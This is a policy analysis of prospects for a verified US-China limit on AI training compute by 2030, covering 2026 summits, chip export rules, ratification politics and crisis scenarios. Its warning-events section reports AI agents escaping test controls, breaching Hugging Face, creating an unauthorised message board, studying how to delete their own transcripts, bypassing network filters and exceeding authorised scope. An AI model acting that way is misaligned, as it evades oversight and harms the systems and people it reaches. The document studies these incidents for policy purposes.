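Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their meetings produced a dialogue on AI, an agreement to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, and an unwritten pledge about military decisions. Neither government has reported any discussion of a limit on training compute.

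What governments do is better evidence of what they want than draft treaties are, especially when they have to give something up to do it. But it shows only what they will accept while their view of AI's dangers stays about the same.

### Three summits

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

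After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on governing AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) attributes this to a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that Washington publicized deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both claimed to have agreed on stability, but they meant different things by it.

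The promise of talks became more definite in late September, when Xi visited Washington and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not only for AI smarter than people. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

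The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term, but *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times, still refers to an "artificial intelligence dialogue". According to the supplement, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the "fairness" on which the two leaders had agreed to base relations meant that neither country would seek "unilateral absolute advantage". American officials have not described their aims in AI that way.

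On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the year's most practical proposal, because both inspectors and developers could use such methods. But a government can share a testing method without revealing anything about its training runs.

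The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in which Xi's statement is much more general: the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

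This pledge would not limit training even if both armed forces kept it perfectly, because it allows them to use a model of any size as long as a person approves the operation.

Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying on the same day that he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them. He later said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). These statements are compatible with each other if the guardrails are light enough, but not with a ban on large training runs.

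The year's diplomacy therefore reached Level 1 at most. The governments have agreed on a standing dialogue, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, they had agreed only in principle to explore the incident mechanism. Level 2 would require a shared FLOP threshold and a duty to declare training runs above it, and neither government has publicly offered either.

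As of early December 2026, the next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but on 4 December he promised only that China would be represented in some way, myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* reports. Agreement there on a definition of a reportable incident, or on a date for exchanging testing methods, would be real progress within Level 1.

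### The chip rule and the race for the lead

The United States put more effort into restricting China's computing power than into limiting its own. On 16 November it issued a rule targeting remote access to AI chips. Chinese companies had generally been able to rent these chips abroad even when they could not buy them. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

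Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a certain amount of computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards that amount, and that the rule also covers chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to such companies. Suppliers must obtain records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

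The threshold equals the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a little over twice MIRI's proposed ceiling. So the American government is prepared to make companies around the world keep track of who uses fairly small amounts of compute. A treaty would need similar records, but this rule applies to a rival's companies and leaves American ones free to train models of any size.

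The Treasury Department is in charge of both policies. Bessent, who heads it, promoted the incident channel, and the department wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, and the law firm WilmerHale takes the bureau's unusual statement about who wrote the rule as evidence of a split within the government. Both sides were arguing about how strictly to restrict China, so neither outcome would have brought a mutual limit closer.

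Bessent told CNBC that the race and the rules on military use were "two very different" matters and that, in the race, "we must stay ahead". Trump put the goal more simply, saying "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argued that staying ahead was safer because AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence. The claim about Chinese models is wrong, since OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Even so, an official who believes that a lead protects the country from AI will think a ceiling makes it less safe.

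China threatened countermeasures against the rule, but its account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who thinks Beijing regards Trump as its best option and wants to stop further export controls. If so, China's friendliness on AI safety may be partly a way to protect its chip supply. China could still enter an agreement for that reason, but it would expect something in return for every step.

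### Why China might distrust a ceiling

In the published Chinese accounts of the summits, China calls for AI to remain under human control but not for slower development. China can meet that demand by regulating how people use AI while its companies train models as large as their chips allow.

Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected more controls whatever the talks produced, and thought the controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Someone who believes this will see little reason to accept a limit while China's chip industry is growing.

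A ceiling would be less unfair to China than this suspicion implies, because both countries would have the same limit per training run and China could catch up with the American frontier. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power, and could still use the extra for experiments and for running models. Beijing might therefore think a ceiling would keep China permanently behind in those areas, even with an equal limit on training runs.

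The obvious way to compensate China would be to relax the chip controls, but that would make the ceiling harder to enforce. Inspectors would have more chips to find in China, and in Gan's model a follower with more compute can catch up faster in secret. The United States could instead offer chips only for declared and monitored sites. China would have to accept the monitoring before it received the chips, and American officials would have to sell advanced chips to a country they accuse of producing dangerous models.

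China's best-developed alternative is to organise other countries. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South. Trump rejects what he calls "globalist regulation", so Washington is more likely to accept a bilateral deal than the broad international arrangements China promotes. The two countries would have to settle that difference before deciding how high to set a compute ceiling.

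### Pressure to slow down and money to continue

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the same theme.

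These calls matter because a ceiling would restrict the companies whose leaders are making them. A government that wanted a limit could expect help from parts of the industry, and any evaluators already working inside the companies would have some of the access that treaty inspectors need. But none of Amodei's three steps is a limit in FLOP, and a leading company may find it easier to support a slowdown that also holds back its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Two months later, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI.

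The public is also worried. In a poll by AP-NORC, a survey centre run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Respondents could say this without committing to anything, so the result doesn't show how many would base their vote on the issue, accept higher costs or welcome Chinese inspectors into an American data centre. A poll on those questions would be much more useful for judging a treaty's chances.

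A few politicians go further than the companies. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

The large sums being invested in AI, however, make a ceiling harder to agree on. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of what they build could still run existing models under a ceiling, but the companies and their investors are paying partly for the chance to train better ones. After Shenzhen, Trump said he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ceiling well below the frontier would have to overcome that objection.

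The administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is not legally enforceable and does not limit training. External auditors could eventually check how much compute companies use, so the accord might help prepare for a reporting threshold. It could also give politicians a reason to say the problem is already solved.

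### How the United States could approve a ceiling

A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Neither party is close to holding 67 seats, so a treaty would need votes from both. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. It approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, only six votes more than the 65 needed with 97 senators voting. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against.

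Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections. Because senators serve six years, those elections also helped determine who would vote on a treaty in 2029 or 2030. About two-thirds of the senators who will sit in those years won their seats in 2024 or 2026. The 2028 elections will fill only the remaining third, apart from any early vacancies.

Democratic gains could help domestic AI regulation without helping an agreement with China. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress will intensely scrutinise how the administration handles chip diversion to China. The allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia's former chief executive, which Beijing calls groundless, make concessions on chips even harder to defend. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that renewed anti-China feeling in Washington was one of the main uncertainties in US-China relations.

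A president could avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by making an executive agreement. But under an American law from 1961, a militarily significant limit on weapons needs either a treaty or an act of Congress. Congress used the second method in 1972, when it approved the SALT I limits on missiles by an ordinary majority. Nobody has tested whether training compute counts as a weapon under the 1961 law.

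The president would probably need Congress to impose a ceiling. Chip export rules cover foreign companies' access to chips and do not let officials forbid Google from training a large model in Iowa. Foreign inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private data centres. Congress created a system of search warrants for Chemical Weapons Convention inspections in 1998, and inspectors did not visit an American commercial plant until 2000, three years after the Senate approved the convention. With a similar delay, a verified ceiling could not be in force by 2030 unless the governments signed it by late 2027. Companies could shorten the delay by admitting inspectors voluntarily, which makes the promises about embedded evaluators more important.

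The administration can act quickly when it wants to. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. In November it issued a rule restricting remote access without waiting for the bill. A president determined to impose a ceiling might interpret existing powers just as broadly, although American companies would certainly challenge that in court.

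### What changes in January 2029

Trump and Xi have relied heavily on their personal relationship. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, and his successor might not inherit that goodwill, although one who feared AI more might not need it to reach an agreement.

At the pace of the INF Treaty or New START, the latest date for signing a ceiling would be between the end of 2029 and early June 2030, which would give a new president roughly 11 to 17 months. That schedule is possible, since Barack Obama signed New START less than 15 months after taking office, but his negotiators inherited methods that both sides had used for years. Work under Trump on testing standards, incident reports and chip counts would therefore make a large difference even if he never signed a ceiling.

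A new US president could also abandon a predecessor's agreement. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Senate approval offers limited protection. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 without another vote, although 93 senators had voted for it. China would have to consider this risk before revealing anything to inspectors, because it could not take the information back if the United States withdrew.

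### Who would open Chinese data centres

In China, the legislature would formally ratify a treaty, but Xi and the Communist Party's Politburo Standing Committee would decide whether to accept it. Xi's current term as party leader ends at the next party congress in 2027. China has no counterpart to the Senate that could block a treaty the leadership wanted, so Beijing could approve one faster than Washington.

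Implementing a ceiling in China would involve many institutions. The Cyberspace Administration already requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, which would give China a basis for declaring training runs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecommunications industry and handles China's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times since 1997, so inspection of Chinese industry has a precedent.

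The security services and the People's Liberation Army would be much harder to persuade. A ceiling has to cover military training runs, but China has never let another nuclear power inspect its missiles and has refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals. Trump again advocated three-way arms control during Xi's September visit, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). If China agreed to such talks, and especially to inspections, that would be strong evidence that it had changed its mind about foreign access.

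China has also used dialogue itself as a bargaining tool. In July 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on nuclear weapons because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could stop AI talks for the same reason. The next serious dispute will show whether the AI dialogue and its incident channel keep working under such pressure.

### States that supply the chips

Two governments could agree to a ceiling by themselves, but to enforce it they would need help from the states that make the chips and those that host large data centres.

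| State | Why its consent matters | Conduct so far | What might make it hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most advanced AI chips | Put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC under export control in 2025 | Fear that Washington and Beijing would bargain over its status |
| Netherlands | Makes the most advanced lithography machines | Has not allowed ASML to sell those machines to China | Chinese retaliation against its companies |
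| Japan | Makes chipmaking chemicals and equipment | Restricted exports of 23 types of equipment in 2023 | Lost sales and its dependence on Chinese minerals |
| South Korea | Makes most high-bandwidth memory | Lets its companies run large chip factories in China, partly under American licences | Risk to those factories |
| Gulf states | Host large new data centres and invest in AI companies | Have accepted American conditions in order to buy chips | Lower returns on what they have built |

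Taiwan has particular reason to worry about a deal between the two presidents. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting quoted Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. Taiwan would probably cooperate with American monitoring of its factories, because it depends on American support. It might resist Chinese inspectors, because their presence could suggest that China had authority over the island. China would not accept any agreement that treated Taiwan as a state.

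The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have mostly cooperated with American controls, despite the cost to their companies. In 2025, after the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, China blocked exports of the chips the company makes in China. The allies' cooperation shows that they can restrict technology when Washington presses them, but not that they would support a treaty that also limited American buyers, who are much more important to their industries. They could accept reporting shipments to both sides relatively easily, but a cap on production, which MIRI's draft allows, would cost them far more.

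The United States has considerable power over the countries that host data centres. The November rule restores licence requirements for advanced chips going to a group of countries that includes the Gulf states, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department has said it could take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Inspectors would need the same figures, but governments that provide them to satisfy American export controls may not want to give them to China.

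### What this conduct reveals

So far, both governments have accepted only commitments that require almost no sacrifice. Neither has given up a chip, delayed a training run or admitted a foreign official to a data centre for the sake of an AI agreement. They have made larger sacrifices to compete with each other, through American export controls and China's effort to build its own chips. This is strong evidence that neither wants a ceiling now, but weaker evidence about 2030, because neither has had to choose between a ceiling and a danger that it took seriously.

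Current statements could understate or overstate what governments will later accept. The Soviet Union refused even a few inspections in 1963 and accepted intrusive ones in 1987. Trump's policy on chips has changed much faster. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, approved the more powerful H200 in December and tightened the rules on renting chips less than a year later. A president who changes course this often might accept a ceiling after a severe shock, but might also abandon it.

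Friendly statements deserve as much caution. China is behind the United States in AI and gives up little by praising restraint while the United States refuses it. American officials can speak of guardrails without committing to anything specific because they have not defined the word. A crisis could even make cooperation harder if each government blamed the other, and Bessent already attributes AI attacks to Chinese models.

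Another summit statement would be weaker evidence about the chances of a verified ceiling than a step that a government would take only if it were seriously considering a limit. A government could invite the other side to inspect one of its data centres, declare its largest training run or pay for a joint test of verification equipment. An American president could ask Congress for the legal power to admit inspectors. China could let foreign experts examine a site that runs Huawei chips. Governments could begin all of these steps before a crisis.

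## Warning events: what a crisis would have to look like

Neither government wants a ceiling now, so a verified ceiling by 2030 probably depends on something changing their minds. A warning event is an incident that makes the danger of AI plain to governments but leaves them able to act. Researchers also use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which influential people fear extreme harm from AI so much that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident could cause one, but so could a speech, a publication or a series of smaller incidents.

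There is no agreed test for such a moment, so it is easy to announce one too early. In 2023 one forecaster estimated a 44% chance that American policymakers were already having one, and a slightly better than even chance that Chinese policymakers were. Neither country has since limited the size of a training run. The several real incidents in 2026 are a better guide. They show how governments respond to a moderate shock, but not how they would respond to a catastrophe.

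### The attacks of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, and combined them with flaws in the platform's systems. They ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

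No person directed the attack. Libertatea's *Povestea celor 12 zile în care OpenAI a pierdut controlul* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 of them took part. OpenAI had given them nearly impossible tasks that required files they could not reach. The agents also studied how to alter or delete transcripts of their own work.

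Reports of other breaches soon followed. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

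### Companies paused, but no government set a limit

OpenAI suspended training of the research model behind the attack, and of related models, on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

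These pauses delayed the companies in a close race, and they show that frontier training can stop at short notice. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and no agreement required it to let anyone check. None of the pauses set a limit in FLOP. By early December, Epoch AI had tested a later version of the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Politicians mostly proposed rules for security and liability. Two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill to create security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By early December,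 Congress was considering independent evaluations, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for some systems, but had reached no consensus (WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). Abroad, the year's incidents led to at most a dialogue and a planned incident channel.

No limit followed, partly because the attack looked like one company's mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), a cybersecurity researcher said he strongly suspected a failure of OpenAI's own controls. People who accept that explanation will ask for stronger isolation and better monitoring, which OpenAI promised.

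The size of the models also did little to support the case for a ceiling. The research model that did most of the hacking was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made widely available on 9 July, two days before the attack. A ceiling high enough to allow GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have allowed the research model too.

Some people concluded that the world needed more AI for defence. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing requests that resembled hacking. Its chief executive called for unrestricted open models, and a researcher at Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that could compete with China's. Sam Altman was in Washington the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack to press for the quick release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity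 warning shot* (2026).

The American government can act quickly against a model that alarms it. In June, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, officials imposed export controls on Fable and on Mythos, the more powerful model behind it. Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. But those controls restricted access to finished models, and officials have not used similar powers to stop a company from training a larger one.

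### The network failures of November

In the week from 12 November, several large American computer systems failed. Microsoft's email service stopped working, and on 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide, the longest such stop since September 2001. Failures then hit JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Rumours of a cyberattack spread online, and people in the United States and Britain rushed to buy generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

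The published explanations point to ordinary faults. The head of the FAA told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced a new router into service on a faulty fibre-optic line, which flooded the network with messages (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). L3Harris, the contractor that employed him, blames an incompatibility between two types of router (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress*, 2026). Microsoft found a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July, until extra traffic exposed it when about 14% of server capacity was unavailable (International Business Times UK, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*). Both Microsoft and the FAA ruled out AI as the cause.

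Some of these findings are preliminary, and they come from the organisations whose systems failed. One Stanford researcher thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out. However, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of hacking with AI. The failures were also less unusual than they seemed. Americans reported more problems to the monitoring site Downdetector that week than in any other week of the past year, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

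AI may still have contributed indirectly. Models now find software flaws so quickly that companies must fix many at once, and Senator Mark Warner said this was straining systems not built for such rapid change. This is a plausible general risk, but it is not part of the explanations given for the Microsoft and FAA failures.

The FAA reported about 12,500 cancelled flights on 13 November, a far more visible disruption than the July attack. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy responded by nearly doubling his funding request for better FAA equipment, to $50 billion, and Trump said Congress now seemed very willing to provide the money. In both cases, the proposed remedy depended more on the cause officials accepted than on how frightening the event was.

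### What would lead governments to a ceiling

A crisis can produce a ceiling only if the two governments can quickly attribute it to AI, with evidence they both accept. Hugging Face reported its intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not tell the company until 20 July that its agents were involved. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing could have spent those days wondering whether the United States had attacked it. The agents' interest in deleting transcripts would have made an innocent explanation harder to prove. Such a crisis could lead to armed threats before anyone proposed a treaty. The planned incident channel could help, provided the two governments agree beforehand to report this kind of event.

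Governments would also have to blame the crisis on the training of ever larger models. The most persuasive evidence would be similar losses of control at several careful companies, preferably in both countries, that began at about the same scale of training and continued despite better isolation. The events of 2026 provided a little of this evidence, because they involved two companies and several models. But Anthropic had misconfigured its tests and OpenAI had missed warnings, so better precautions remained a reasonable response.

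If officials blamed careless companies, they might nationalise the largest developers and continue training in government facilities. State ownership would make one part of a ceiling easier, because a government can stop its own project without first passing a law. But the project would probably become more secret, more military and less open to foreign inspectors. Military demand is already growing. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

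A crisis caused by criminals would not clearly strengthen the case for a ceiling either. In November the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source tool built on a language model, to automate attacks on banks, hospitals and other targets. A limit on future training runs would not take such tools from people who already have them. Governments would more likely respond by speeding up repairs and restricting who can use the models.

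A ceiling by 2030 probably requires a crisis that alarms the American and Chinese governments at once, such as AI agents that spread through both countries' networks and that neither government can control. Research on risk awareness moments suggests that alarming one government might be enough, because it could offer the other incentives to join. But the obvious American offer, more chips, would make a ceiling harder to police, and the two governments would have little time to agree on terms.

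A crisis that hurt only one country could speed up the race. An attack on American hospitals by a Chinese model would probably strengthen Bessent's argument that the United States is safest when it leads. China could likewise conclude from an attack by an American model that it is safest when China leads.

The danger must also seem large enough to outweigh the commercial loss. Let C be the cost of a ceiling, L the loss from a catastrophe, and Δp the amount by which a ceiling lowers the probability of that catastrophe. A government that weighed only these would accept the ceiling if:

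Δp × L > C

If a ceiling cost $1 trillion and a catastrophe $20 trillion, the ceiling would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than five percentage points to be worth its cost. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the warning event itself need not cause a trillion dollars of damage. It would have to convince governments that a catastrophe is likely and that a ceiling would make it less likely. A government that thought more capable AI would protect it might conclude that a ceiling would not reduce the probability of catastrophe, or would even increase it, and respond to the same event by training larger models. A ceiling near the frontier would cost less than a low one, so governments could accept it after a smaller shock.

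A crisis could also be too severe to help. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening until a "catastrophic error" forced everyone to reconsider. He was talking about military AI, and such an error there would be especially hard to negotiate over. If one country's AI system sank another's warship, both armed forces would be on alert and both governments under pressure to retaliate. Neither would readily let foreign inspectors into the data centres that its forces relied on. The Cuban missile crisis helped arms control partly because it frightened both leaders without leading to war.

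Finally, a detailed proposal must be ready, because officials in a hurry tend to use plans they already have. The FAA's modernisation began a year before the November failure, so Duffy could ask for more money for an existing programme. Several groups have drafted AI agreements, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new campaign, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development and models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But neither government has adopted a draft with a FLOP limit and inspection rules. Export controls and military AI programmes already have staff, budgets and legal powers, so they would be the easier response to a sudden crisis.

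Phil Aroneanu, who directs Irreplaceable, expects political resistance to AI regulation to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken. He has an interest in saying so, but rapid change is possible. If it happened, politicians would have little time to write better drafts, so the quality of those already available would matter a great deal.

### How late a crisis could come

Suppose negotiators start with no text, need 18 months to reach a signed agreement, and need another 12 months to bring it into force, install the equipment and begin inspections. The crisis would then have to happen by the middle of 2028. With a prepared text and simple inspections, ten months of negotiation and six of installation might be enough, so the crisis could happen as late as about the end of August 2029.

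| | Starting from nothing | With a prepared text and simple inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis to signature | 18 months | 10 months |
| Signature to a ceiling in force with inspections | 12 months | 6 months |
| Latest date for the crisis | End of June 2028 | End of August 2029 |
| Latest date for signature | End of December 2029 | End of June 2030 |

With preparation, a suitable crisis could come as late as about 33 months after early December 2026 and still lead to a ceiling by 2030, compared with about 19 months without it. If the chance of such a crisis were small and the same every month, the extra time would make it about 1.7 times as likely that one came in time. The gain would be larger if crises became more likely as models improved. Preparation is therefore valuable even to people who doubt that a crisis will come.

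The faster schedule is very ambitious. Negotiators would have to work as quickly as they did on the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, though that treaty had no inspectors. Inspections would then have to start as quickly as they did under the INF Treaty, whose rules had taken years to negotiate, and would have to rely on human inspectors and chip counts.

Even the slower schedule may be too optimistic. A 2023 forecast estimated that it would take about four years to get from a risk awareness moment to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years, already assuming that fear would hurry negotiators. If talks took four years and installation took one, the moment would have had to come by the end of 2025 for a ceiling to be in force by the end of 2030. Two years of talks would move that date to the end of 2027.

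American politics would make both dates harder to meet. Talks that began in mid-2028 would run through a presidential campaign and continue under a new president. Talks after a crisis in August 2029 would avoid the change of president. But if an agreement were signed the following June, Congress would have only six months to give inspectors access to private data centres, a step that took years for chemical plants.

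Alarm would also have to last until an agreement was signed. Four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Congress still had not agreed on a response. A single incident might not keep governments negotiating for 18 months, but repeated incidents or a continuing danger might.

### Ceilings imposed by force or after a catastrophe

In some extreme and unlikely scenarios, governments would reach a ceiling without ordinary negotiations. In one that MIRI has considered, China obtains a ceiling by threatening war. China might take that risk if it believed an American superintelligence was close and would leave China permanently defenceless. The United States could accept within weeks, because the threat would replace the usual bargaining over gains and losses.

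Getting inspectors into both countries would be harder. China would have little reason to trust a promise made under threat, so it would demand access to American data centres, and the United States would presumably demand access to Chinese ones in return. If only American sites were open, the ceiling would not be verified, even if inspectors enforced it strictly there. The coerced country would also have a strong motive to hide chips and obstruct inspectors, as Iraq did after its defeat in 1991. The ceiling could be verified if access were mutual, but it would probably last only as long as the threat was believable.

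A ceiling agreed after mass harm would have better prospects. If an AI system helped cause an epidemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people in many countries, and investigators traced the system's abilities to the scale of its training, commercial objections would carry much less weight. Governments might quickly accept inspectors with broad access, including to undeclared sites, and most other states might join. This is the most plausible route to Level 5. A ceiling reached this way would also be the most likely of the extreme outcomes to be verified and to last, because both powers would want it.

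Mass harm would not guarantee an agreement, as the failure of the Baruch Plan after Hiroshima showed. If the harm came from a model with public parameters, people could keep using copies of it despite a ban on larger training runs. Governments would also have to keep lowering the ceiling as training methods improved, long after the first shock had passed.

A war, a blockade or a major earthquake could also lead to a ceiling by closing the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced AI chips. A shortage alone would not be a ceiling, because the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents could still complete more than 100 training runs of Grok 4's size at once. But neither country could add computing power quickly, so each would give up less by accepting a limit. Inspectors would have few new chips to track, and the old ones would gradually wear out.

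Whether anyone could verify such a ceiling would depend on why production stopped. After an earthquake, the two governments might exchange chip counts and admit inspectors, although scarcity would give each a reason to hoard chips. They almost certainly would not share counts or allow inspections during a war over Taiwan. Without further controls, the ceiling would probably last only until new factories opened, since both countries could then resume the race. It could last longer if they agreed that the new factories would make only inference chips and admit monitors from the start.

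## Forecasts: how likely a verified ceiling is by 2030

Forecasters' odds of an AI agreement between the United States and China by about 2030 range from 5% to 34%, mostly because the forecasting questions differ in what counts as a yes. None of the questions describes a verified ceiling exactly, so estimating the likelihood of one means adjusting the closest forecasts or multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it.

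### What forecasters expect

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates, showed a 5% chance in early June 2026 for "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?", from 110 forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as people can. Metaculus also showed a 9% chance for "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?", from 144 forecasters. The first figure appeared in the list of questions beside *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, and the second in the list beside *US restricts compute before 2026?*. Both predate the July attack on Hugging Face and the autumn summits.

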